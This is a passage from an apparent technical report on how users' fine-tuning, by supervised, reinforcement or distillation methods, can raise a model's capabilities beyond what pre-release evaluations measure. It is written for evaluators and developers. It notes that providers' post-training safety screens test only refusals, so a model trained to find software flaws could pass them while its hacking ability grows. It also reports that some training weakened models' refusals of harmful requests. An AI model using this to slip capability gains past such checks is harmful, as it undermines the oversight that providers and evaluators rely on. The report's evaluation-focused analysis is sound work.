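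Anyone with the hardware can use the same software as the developer of GLM. But the hardware is expensive and good tasks take work to prepare, so the software alone doesn't let a hobbyist do what the developer does.

### From closed models to open-weight ones

The easiest way to train a strong reasoning model against a custom grader in May 2025 was to pay OpenAI, but in December 2026 it is to choose an open-weight model and pay Tinker, Together AI or one of their competitors to train it. Microsoft moved in the same direction in late 2025, when it added Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss models to its fine-tuning service and promised that they would be as easy to use as OpenAI's.

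Part of the reason is OpenAI's withdrawal. More companies can also enter the business when the weights are public, because a host needs only hardware, engineers and a licence that allows it. No developer has to give permission or worry about a customer extracting its secrets.

This makes inability claims easier to defend for closed models and harder for open-weight ones. If nobody outside the company can train a closed model, users can raise its measured score only through better prompts, better tools and more attempts, all of which an evaluator can try before release. But this holds only while the company keeps training closed to users. Microsoft's preview of GPT-5 shows how quietly a stronger model can become trainable. A developer whose assessment assumed that users couldn't train the model would need to redo it before letting them.

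The developer of an open-weight model has no such protection, and no time after release to learn what training can do before others can train the model. Thinking Machines says several models became available for training on Tinker the day their developers released them.

### What the providers check

OpenAI's checks are the best documented. They begin with the customer's identity, since only verified organisations could use reinforcement fine-tuning at launch. One user wrote on the company's forum that they didn't want to hand over government identification and so couldn't use it. Verification probably deters some people who plan to misuse a model, and it lets a company keep out those it has banned, but it doesn't restrict what a verified customer teaches the model. Since its waiting list ended, Tinker has been open to anyone who signs up.

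When a customer starts a job, OpenAI also automatically screens the training and test files, and training can't begin until the screening finishes. This made more sense for supervised fine-tuning, where the file contains the answers the model will learn to give, so someone who wants to teach a model to write threats has to upload threats. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the file may contain only questions and a short reference for the grader, and the model works out the answers during training. For example, a file of programs with instructions to find the faulty line in each looks the same whether it comes from a company protecting its own software or from someone preparing to attack another company's software.

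After training, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories:

- advice that violates the company's policies
- threatening harassment
- hate
- threatening hate
- "sensitive" data
- "highly sensitive" data
- illicit advice
- propaganda
- instructions for self-harm
- expressions of intent to self-harm
- sexual content
- sexual content involving minors
- violence

Each category has a threshold for failed test answers. If a model exceeds the threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed, so that the customer can fix the data and train again. If a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model also goes through safety screening before the customer can use it.

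These tests address a real problem, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it. But they examine only what the model is willing to produce. The category closest to a dangerous capability is illicit advice, and OpenAI's example of such a request is how to shoplift. A model can pass because it refuses to answer or because it has nothing harmful to offer, and the result doesn't show which.

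Suppose a customer trains a model to find flaws in software, and its success rate on capture-the-flag challenges rises from 5% to 40%. Its output is no more hateful, violent or sexual than before, and it still refuses to explain how to shoplift, so it would pass all 13 tests. OpenAI would have to run the challenges before and after the training to notice the change, and its guide to the service mentions no such test.

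The other providers have published less. AWS's launch announcement covers data format validation, encryption and customer privacy, but doesn't mention a misuse check. Together AI's product page refers to "safeguards", but these stop a faulty training step from damaging the model. Microsoft's service automatically pauses a job once it has cost $5,000, which protects the customer's budget. None of these companies advertises a test for gains in dangerous capability, though any of them may have rules and internal monitoring that it doesn't advertise on a product page.

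Monitoring and revocation apply once a model is in use, and are much of the reason Thinking Machines ranks its service as safer than publishing weights. The argument is sound for o4-mini, which customers could never download. It is weaker for an open-weight model on a service that allows downloads, because the provider's control ends when the customer saves the file. Revocation also hinders a determined user less than it used to, because Together AI designed its service to be compatible with code written for Tinker. A customer who loses access to one can run the same script on the other.

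Hosts of open-weight models have a reasonable defence for not checking strictly. A strict check on Tinker would mostly send bad customers to a competitor or to their own hardware, and it would burden everyone else. Testing every custom model for dangerous capabilities would also be expensive, since the more realistic tests involve long tasks and expert graders. This defence is weaker for a closed model, because only the provider can offer the training, so customers couldn't avoid a check by going elsewhere. A cheaper alternative to testing every custom model is for the developer to train the model once on dangerous tasks, as hard as it can, before customers can fine-tune it, and measure how far the score rises.

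Providers could also make more use of the training data they already have. OpenAI's service ran the graders itself and logged the average reward throughout each job, so OpenAI could see how much every customer's model had improved at that customer's own task. A reviewer could have looked for jobs in sensitive fields where the reward rose steeply, and tested only those models. Tinker and Together AI can't do this as easily, because the scoring happens in the customer's code. They see the prompts, the model's answers and the scores, but would have to infer what the customer is rewarding.

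## What limits supervised training and what limits reinforcement training

Evaluators have mostly relied on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If reinforcement can take the same model further, their tests understate what a user with a grader could achieve. On some tasks, supervised training stops at the level of whoever wrote the examples and reinforcement doesn't, which is the usual reason for expecting reinforcement to go further. But reinforcement has its own limits, and supervised training has done better in several direct comparisons.

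### The demonstrator and the recogniser

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires a person or model that can already do the task. It trains the model to imitate the answers in its data, so if a demonstrator solves 60% of a set of problems and the model copies the demonstrator perfectly, the model also solves 60%. If no available expert or model can find a certain kind of software flaw, there are no examples to copy.

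Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to recognise success, so a program that checks for checkmate could help train a model to play chess far better than the program's author.

The demonstrator's skill limits supervised training less strictly than this suggests. A user can discard the demonstrator's wrong answers before training, and a model that learns only from the right ones may score above 60%. This requires a way to recognise wrong answers, so the user is already relying on a grader. The demonstrator can also be a program. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used a search algorithm to find correct moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

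Reinforcement training with a grader learned from a dataset often works better than training directly on that dataset, and the reason isn't obvious. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that the grader can't contain more information than the dataset, and that sampling from the model adds none. They prove that the two methods give the same result under idealised conditions. The explanation they find most support for is that, on many tasks, checking an output is simpler than producing one. A simple checker is easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement then has to search only among the models that satisfy it.

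The experiments concern summaries that people preferred, which are very different from hacking or chemistry. If anything, the argument is stronger for a grader that runs a program and checks the result, because it adds information that was not in any dataset. If the argument is right, reinforcement should help most where answers are hard to produce and easy to check.

### What holds reinforcement back

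Reinforcement training works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried it on an 11-billion-parameter Llama base model without SFT first, and every run failed because the model's output rambled and the grader couldn't extract an answer to score. Lin and colleagues had a similar problem and fixed it with ten steps of SFT. An evaluator whose reinforcement run fails without prior SFT has therefore learned little until they try again after first training the model on some worked examples.

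Model size also matters, though how much is unclear. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Gains appeared at 32 billion parameters and above. But the company also trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

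The second limit is what the grader can check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a reward for the final answer. They cut the model's written reasoning short at different points and measured whether its answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. Where that dependence ended up very low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Training improved accuracy, but some of the gains came from shortcuts, which may not work on problems unlike the user's own.

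Each score also carries very little information. A pass/fail score gives at most one bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, since nearly every result is the same failure. A worked example gives the model a target for every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns who won but not which moves mattered. It compares SFT to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions a novice rarely reaches. A model trained with SFT has no examples of how to recover from an early mistake that its teacher never made.

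### Memorising and generalising

Chu and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison of supervised and reinforcement training. In their card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards arithmetically to make 24. They trained it with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then tested it with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, they trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". The prompt always explained the new rule. Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and used equal computing power.

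| What changed in the test | Start | After reinforcement | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Directions (text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions (images) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red suits instead of black (images) | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities (images) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on every changed test. Reinforcement training improved it on the card game with new values, but the gains were small and depended on a generous set-up in which the model got feedback from a checker on what was wrong and could try again. The gain was about 6 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 points with one.

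Lin and colleagues suspected the SFT data was to blame. In their replication with Sokoban, a Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the familiar commands and none when the prompt renamed them. When they scored its answers to the renamed prompts by the old names, it solved 93%. So the model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied during training. Varying the command names in the training data raised its score on unseen names to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning as well raised it to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement training. On the hardest puzzles, SFT with both changes scored 40% and reinforcement training scored 10%.

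This explains the original failure well, but makes a less convincing case for SFT over reinforcement. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from the correct answers of another model, which they had first trained by reinforcement on the same tasks, so their method still depended on reinforcement. Their reinforcement baseline also looks weak in places, since the Llama version solved only 43% of the *familiar* Sokoban puzzles. On the card game with five cards instead of four, the Llama model did better with reinforcement than with SFT (37% against 23%).

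Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that many earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a stronger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Even worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Poor solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little or nothing from good ones. The long solutions also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, even though they were trained only on mathematics.

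Ren and colleagues didn't run reinforcement training for comparison, so their results show that SFT can generalise, but not which method generalises better. Others have tried to close the gap between the two by changing the SFT method or its data. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, improved results by scaling each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filtered the training examples.

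SFT seems to memorise when the examples are narrow, short or badly chosen. An evaluator who fine-tunes for one pass on a few thousand answers without reasoning has run a weak test, and should improve the supervised training before considering reinforcement.

### Copying a stronger model

SFT outperformed reinforcement training by a wide margin in an experiment by DeepSeek. The company trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, by reinforcement for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained another copy by distillation, which here meant SFT alone on 800,000 examples generated with R1, DeepSeek's own much larger reasoning model. The reinforcement-trained copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on a programming test, while the distilled copy scored 72.6% and 57.2%.

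Later results are more mixed. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares average scores across each developer's tests. Distillation beat reinforcement by 13 points in DeepSeek's comparison (71.55 to 58.45), but by less than 2 in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, using a 24-billion-parameter model (60.71 to 58.91). In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement beat distillation in almost all cases when both used the same questions, and that distillation followed by reinforcement beat either alone.

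The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of teacher. R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the model trained on its answers, so that model had more to learn than it would have from a teacher only slightly ahead of it. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found that distillation widened the range of problems a small model could solve only if the teacher's answers contained new knowledge as well as good reasoning habits.

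The demonstrator limit still applies to distillation, which can spread an ability with little compute, but only once some model has it. R1 itself learned to reason largely by reinforcement, and DeepSeek says that going beyond human ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement.

### Learning from one's own attempts and learning from scores

SFT and reinforcement training differ both in whether the model trains on its own answers and in whether a score decides which answers to favour, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either difference. Two newer methods separate the two by giving the model detailed feedback on its own attempts.

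| Method | Who writes the training answers | Feedback | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | A target for every token | Worked answers |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | The model in training | One score per answer | A grader |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | A stronger model's view of every token | A stronger model |
| Self-distillation | The model in training | Its own view of every token after reading an example | Worked answers |

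In on-policy distillation, the model attempts a problem, and a stronger model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then moves the first model's probabilities towards the stronger model's. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this with reinforcement, starting both from an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the approach, raising a similar model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimated, by extrapolation, that ordinary SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

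Self-distillation needs no stronger model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only the prompt *q*. The teacher is the same model with a worked example *c* added to its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

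If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, training makes the student more likely to produce that token. The method works because a capable model can often do a task once it has read an example. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time unaided and 100% of the time when shown the relevant example.

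Thinking Machines Lab, which offers self-distillation on Tinker, reports tool-use scores of 42.9% before training, 63.2% after SFT and 70.6% after self-distillation. The extra 7.4 points can't have come from outcome scores, because self-distillation used no outcome grader. They might have come from the teacher's answers, which suited the student better than the original examples did. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. This beat ordinary SFT but fell short of full self-distillation, so learning from its own attempts did help the student.

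The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the examples, but it did 4 points better at 7 billion parameters and 7 points better at 14 billion. It was also poor at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. It still needs a demonstrator. A model can learn more from its own attempts than from somebody else's, but only an outcome score can reward an answer for being better than every example.

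### Forgetting

Training on one task can damage a model's other abilities. This matters for claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities because a real attack takes many skills. A model that gets better at finding software flaws but worse at following instructions may be no more dangerous overall.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of 3-billion-parameter models with different settings on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while those trained by SFT lost a substantial amount. The losses were worst after training on mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

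They then compared four methods on the chemistry task to test whether learning from its own attempts or being penalized for wrong answers helped the model keep its earlier abilities. GRPO, which uses both, preserved those abilities about as well as a method that trained the model only on its own correct answers. Ordinary SFT and a method that contrasted other people's right and wrong answers both caused much more forgetting. Learning from its own attempts, rather than the penalty, therefore protects the model's earlier abilities.

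Reinforcement training causes less forgetting than SFT, apparently because it changes the model less. It trains on the model's own answers, which are by definition ones the model was already fairly likely to give. In a toy experiment with images of digits, the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, closely predicted forgetting (R² = 0.96). It did so less closely in language models (R² = 0.71). In the toy experiment, a model trained with SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting model's own output forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement.

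Self-distillation also provides much of this benefit. In the 2026 experiments, a model trained with it learned three skills in turn and kept each of them, while a model trained with SFT lost earlier skills as it learned new ones. A downstream user could therefore add skills to a model one at a time, with or without a grader. An evaluator who sees SFT damage a model's general abilities can't assume that a user's training would do the same.

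### Which method should win

The best method depends mainly on what the user has to learn from.

| What the user has | Best choice |
|---|---|
| A much stronger model, with access to its token probabilities | On-policy distillation |
| Only the written answers of a stronger model | SFT on the correct ones, then reinforcement if there is a grader |
| Some worked examples and a grader | A little SFT, then reinforcement |
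| Worked examples but no grader | Self-distillation for a capable model, careful SFT for a weak one |
| A grader, no examples, and a model that sometimes succeeds | Reinforcement |
| A grader, no examples, and a model that never succeeds | Easier problems or hints first, then reinforcement |

The method in the first row has the best evidence, though most of it comes from mathematics. It usually requires an open-weight teacher, because providers of closed models rarely share full token probabilities. The evidence for combining SFT with reinforcement training is also good, and developers routinely do it. The evidence for self-distillation comes from fewer experiments, all with fairly small models.

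Distillation looks less important for dangerous capabilities than these results suggest. Someone who already has a stronger model that will help with an attack has little reason to train a weaker one. Developers should worry about training that takes a model beyond anything else its users can get. Those users have no stronger model to learn from, so they have to rely on human expertise or a grader. SFT or self-distillation will probably go further if experts have written plenty of good solutions and checking a new one takes weeks in a laboratory. Reinforcement training should do better if experts are scarce and a program can check the result in seconds, as with many tasks in software security. In those cases, an evaluator who has tried only SFT will have set *g*, the allowance for later gains, too low.

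## Whether reinforcement training goes beyond the starting model

A developer can't try every training run that its users might attempt, but it can sample its own model hundreds of times on a task with relatively little compute. Those samples indicate the limit of what any user could gain if reinforcement only makes the model more reliable at problems it already sometimes solves, but not if it also lets the model solve new ones. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about which is true. The evidence now suggests that ordinary training on short questions mostly makes the model more reliable at what it can already do, while training on long tasks, or with some help at the start, can enable it to solve new problems.

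### Many attempts at one problem

The debate relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For a success rate of *p* per attempt, the formula is the same as for a group of rollouts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

Suppose a starting model solves each problem in a test in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems in 60% of attempts and never solves the other half.

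| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 50.0% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The two curves cross at about 34 attempts, beyond which the starting model does better. The trained model is much more useful in practice, since most people want a right answer the first time, but it can no longer solve half of the problems.

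In practice nobody knows *p*. An evaluator who makes *n* attempts and sees *c* successes can estimate pass@k for any *k* up to *n* as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. For example, with 2 successes in 64 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 23.6%.

### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open-weight models with reinforcement-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.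 On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

The starting models could also solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that their trained versions solved. The range of problems a model could solve narrowed further as training went on. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

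Yue and colleagues trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the starting model's pass@256. The shortfall hardly depended on the algorithm, ranging from 42.6 to 43.9 points on problems like those in training. Distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's worked solutions beat its starting model at both small and large *k*. This fits the previous section's explanation that a stronger teacher supplies information the model didn't have.

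### How far that conclusion holds

Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at each problem would get about 64% of the problems right. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved seven problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts. One was too ambiguous to judge, and for five of the other six the model had produced at least one sound solution. The trained model had done so for four out of six. The sample is small, but the curves also crossed on programming tests, where guessing is close to impossible because a program must pass a whole set of checks. Guessing may inflate the scores at large *k*, but it doesn't seem to explain why the curves cross.

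A better objection concerns the length of training, because Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer runs would give a different result. Later in 2025, the ProRL project trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) says the trained model found solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. But ProRL also used methods to keep the model's answers varied and periodically reset part of the training, so the longer training may not fully explain the result.

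The result also depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most commonly, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue's team had reported, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the starting models very rarely solved, pass@1024 rose instead. Qwen's went from 34% to 51%, and its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%, although it had trained only on mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming-contest test.

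Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so its true success rate is rarely exactly zero. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1024 (the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds) rises from 1% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can help a model solve more problems in this way without adding any new strategy, by making rare strategies more common. A theorist could call this sharpening, but it would look like a new ability to an evaluator who had sampled the model 1,000 times without seeing a success.

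Comparing solutions doesn't settle whether training takes a model beyond its starting abilities. Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by approach. After training, the model used fewer approaches per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used an approach absent from the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that an approach was new to the model.

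### Long tasks and combined skills

Improvements on individual steps multiply when a task has many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step task. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so there is about a 73% chance that 128 attempts would all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability of completing the task rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, almost 70 times as high.

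One test used invented systems of algebra, such as one based on the rotors of a cipher machine. The models trained only on single operations and then had to carry out chains of two to five. The starting models had failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least an eighth of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered. Failing 128 times also only means that the success rate is probably below 2.3%, so more sampling would have revealed some of these abilities in the starting models.

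Other experiments found that skills don't combine so easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement training, but almost always failed problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of short algebra exercises. If the model had seen two-part chains during supervised training, reinforcement training extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement training brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

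The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in how much they require beyond the individual steps. Wang's chains repeat one kind of operation, and most models can already carry a result into the next step. A model that has never combined two skills may need examples first. A downstream user can supply those, so the failure in *Select and Improve* should not much reassure a developer.

Reinforcement training produces more consistent gains on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, although the earliest evidence is thin. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 and the reinforcement-trained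 model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. SFT on the same 200 training problems lowered the number solved to 73. The evidence that reinforcement did better than SFT is stronger, because the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed and missed only one that the SFT model solved.

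In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts increased, across four kinds of task. To find where the advantage came from, they compared the models' next actions in the same situations. The trained model chose the better action less than half the time, but in about two-thirds of cases when the researchers had inserted a mistake. From those situations, it finished 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

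The starting model might well have taken each of the trained model's actions separately, but it was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence, because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as in Wang's example. The trained model's advantage shrank when the models had only a few turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. An evaluator who limits the number of turns to save money could therefore miss most of what a user's training adds. This matters for attacks on computer systems, where an attacker usually has time to recover from a failed step.

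The largest example comes from a downstream user, Cursor, which makes a programming tool. It started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both the average score and the best score from several attempts rising throughout the reinforcement stage. Cursor concludes that this training did more than favour solutions the model could already find. The gains were measured from the model after its extra training on code, so they don't show how much reinforcement alone would have improved the original Kimi.

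### Getting past zero success

With a pass/fail grader, a problem that the model always fails contributes nothing to training. Users have several ways around this.

The easiest way to train a model on tasks it never solves is to give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on an old computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by their coloured patterns. The model had to write its solutions in a programming language invented for the study, so it couldn't have seen any during pretraining. On one set of 100 test puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle. If the puzzles were equally hard, those 12,800 failures put its true success rate below about 1 in 4,300.

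Ordinary reinforcement training with a pass/fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. This helped at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. At that point they switched to the pass/fail reward. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

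This is the clearest case of training that went beyond what sampling had revealed. It also shows how a failed training run can mislead. A developer who had tried only the pass/fail reward, or who had used both rewards but stopped after 400 steps of the second stage, would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

Users can also give the model a few worked solutions and match the practice problems to its ability, which researchers call a curriculum. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began each round by having the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times. They then took 20 problems that the model solved very rarely or never, had a teacher model write solutions, and used these for a small amount of SFT. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough for the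 model to solve sometimes. Each new round started with the improved model.

After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so the trained models must also have failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

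Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. One model, distilled from a version of R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, although DeepSeek's earlier distilled models did well on the same competition. If the test cut off its long answers, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish in time. The teacher's solutions also added outside knowledge, so the experiment isn't a pure test of reinforcement. Still, a user could do the same training, which needed only about 60 worked solutions per model.

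Hints work without a separate stage of supervised training. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) began training with two worked examples before half of the prompts, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a terse programming language used in finance. The starting model had been trained on a lot of Q code but solved none of the test problems, and showing it examples without further training raised its success rate to 0.4%. Ordinary reinforcement with partial credit raised it to 5.0%, and reinforcement with hints raised it to 26.3%, with no examples shown during the test.

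An evaluator relying on careful prompting would have recorded 0.4%. But hints don't always help this much. With a different training algorithm, they improved results on three of five puzzle tasks and worsened them on the other two.

Users can even get the hints from the model they are training. Chen and colleagues had one copy of a model split hard questions into easier ones, and rewarded it when a model given the easier questions solved the original at least once in several attempts. When a second copy did badly on a problem, they gave it the easier questions as help, then trained it to reproduce its successful solutions without that help. The method requires questions with known answers, but no stronger model or human solutions.

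### Compute curves that level off

Even when training works, the gains don't necessarily continue. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how success rates rise with computing power. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $R_C$ is the rate after using compute $C$, and $A$ is the plateau that the curve approaches. $C_{mid}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 2, close to one of the fitted values, training with twice $C_{mid}$ gives 80% of the total gain, and training with four times $C_{mid}$ gives 94%.

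The curves predicted long runs well. The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. But the level of the plateau depended on the training method and the model. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised it, and the larger model exceeded the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement compute. An evaluator who finds a plateau has therefore found the limit of one method on one model, and a user with a better method could exceed it.

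A short run may also not show whether performance will plateau. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, one that levels off and one that keeps rising by the same amount each time the computing power doubles. The curves were almost identical over those steps. When they continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone followed the rising curve more closely, while the run that included programming levelled off.

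Sun's puzzles are even harder for this approach, because a curve fitted to hundreds of steps of near-zero success would not predict the jump that followed. The curves also describe the average success rate on problems similar to the training set. They would level off whether training had exhausted the abilities already in the model or had added new ones and then stopped, so a plateau can't show whether training only sharpens existing abilities.

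### What repeated sampling can rule out

Suppose a helpful-only variant solves 5% of a set of hacking exercises on the first attempt and 20% within 256 attempts. If reinforcement only makes the model more reliable at exercises it can already sometimes solve, a user could raise the first-attempt score to about 20% at most. The evaluator can estimate this limit without guessing which algorithm or grader the user will choose. The estimate will often overstate the danger, since the trained models in Yue's comparison stayed more than 40 points below the equivalent limit, but overstating the danger is safer than understating it.

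Even then, the reliability of the limit depends on how many samples the evaluator took. A training run makes far more attempts, so it can find rare successes that the evaluator missed. For example, each of the 200-step runs by Cheng and colleagues produced about 1.6 million rollouts.

If reinforcement training can teach a model to complete tasks it never completed before, then its earlier failures don't show the limit of what it could do after training. Sampling is still useful if the evaluator also records how far each attempt got. For a long attack, the evaluator can measure the success rate on each step and estimate how often the whole attack would succeed if training improved every step. A model that fails every complete task but gets through most of the steps is a much better candidate for training than one that fails at the beginning. The Qwen model in the factory puzzles never wrote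 a fully correct program in 12,800 attempts, but its programs passed enough individual test cases for a user to start training it.

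## Gains measured on users' own tasks

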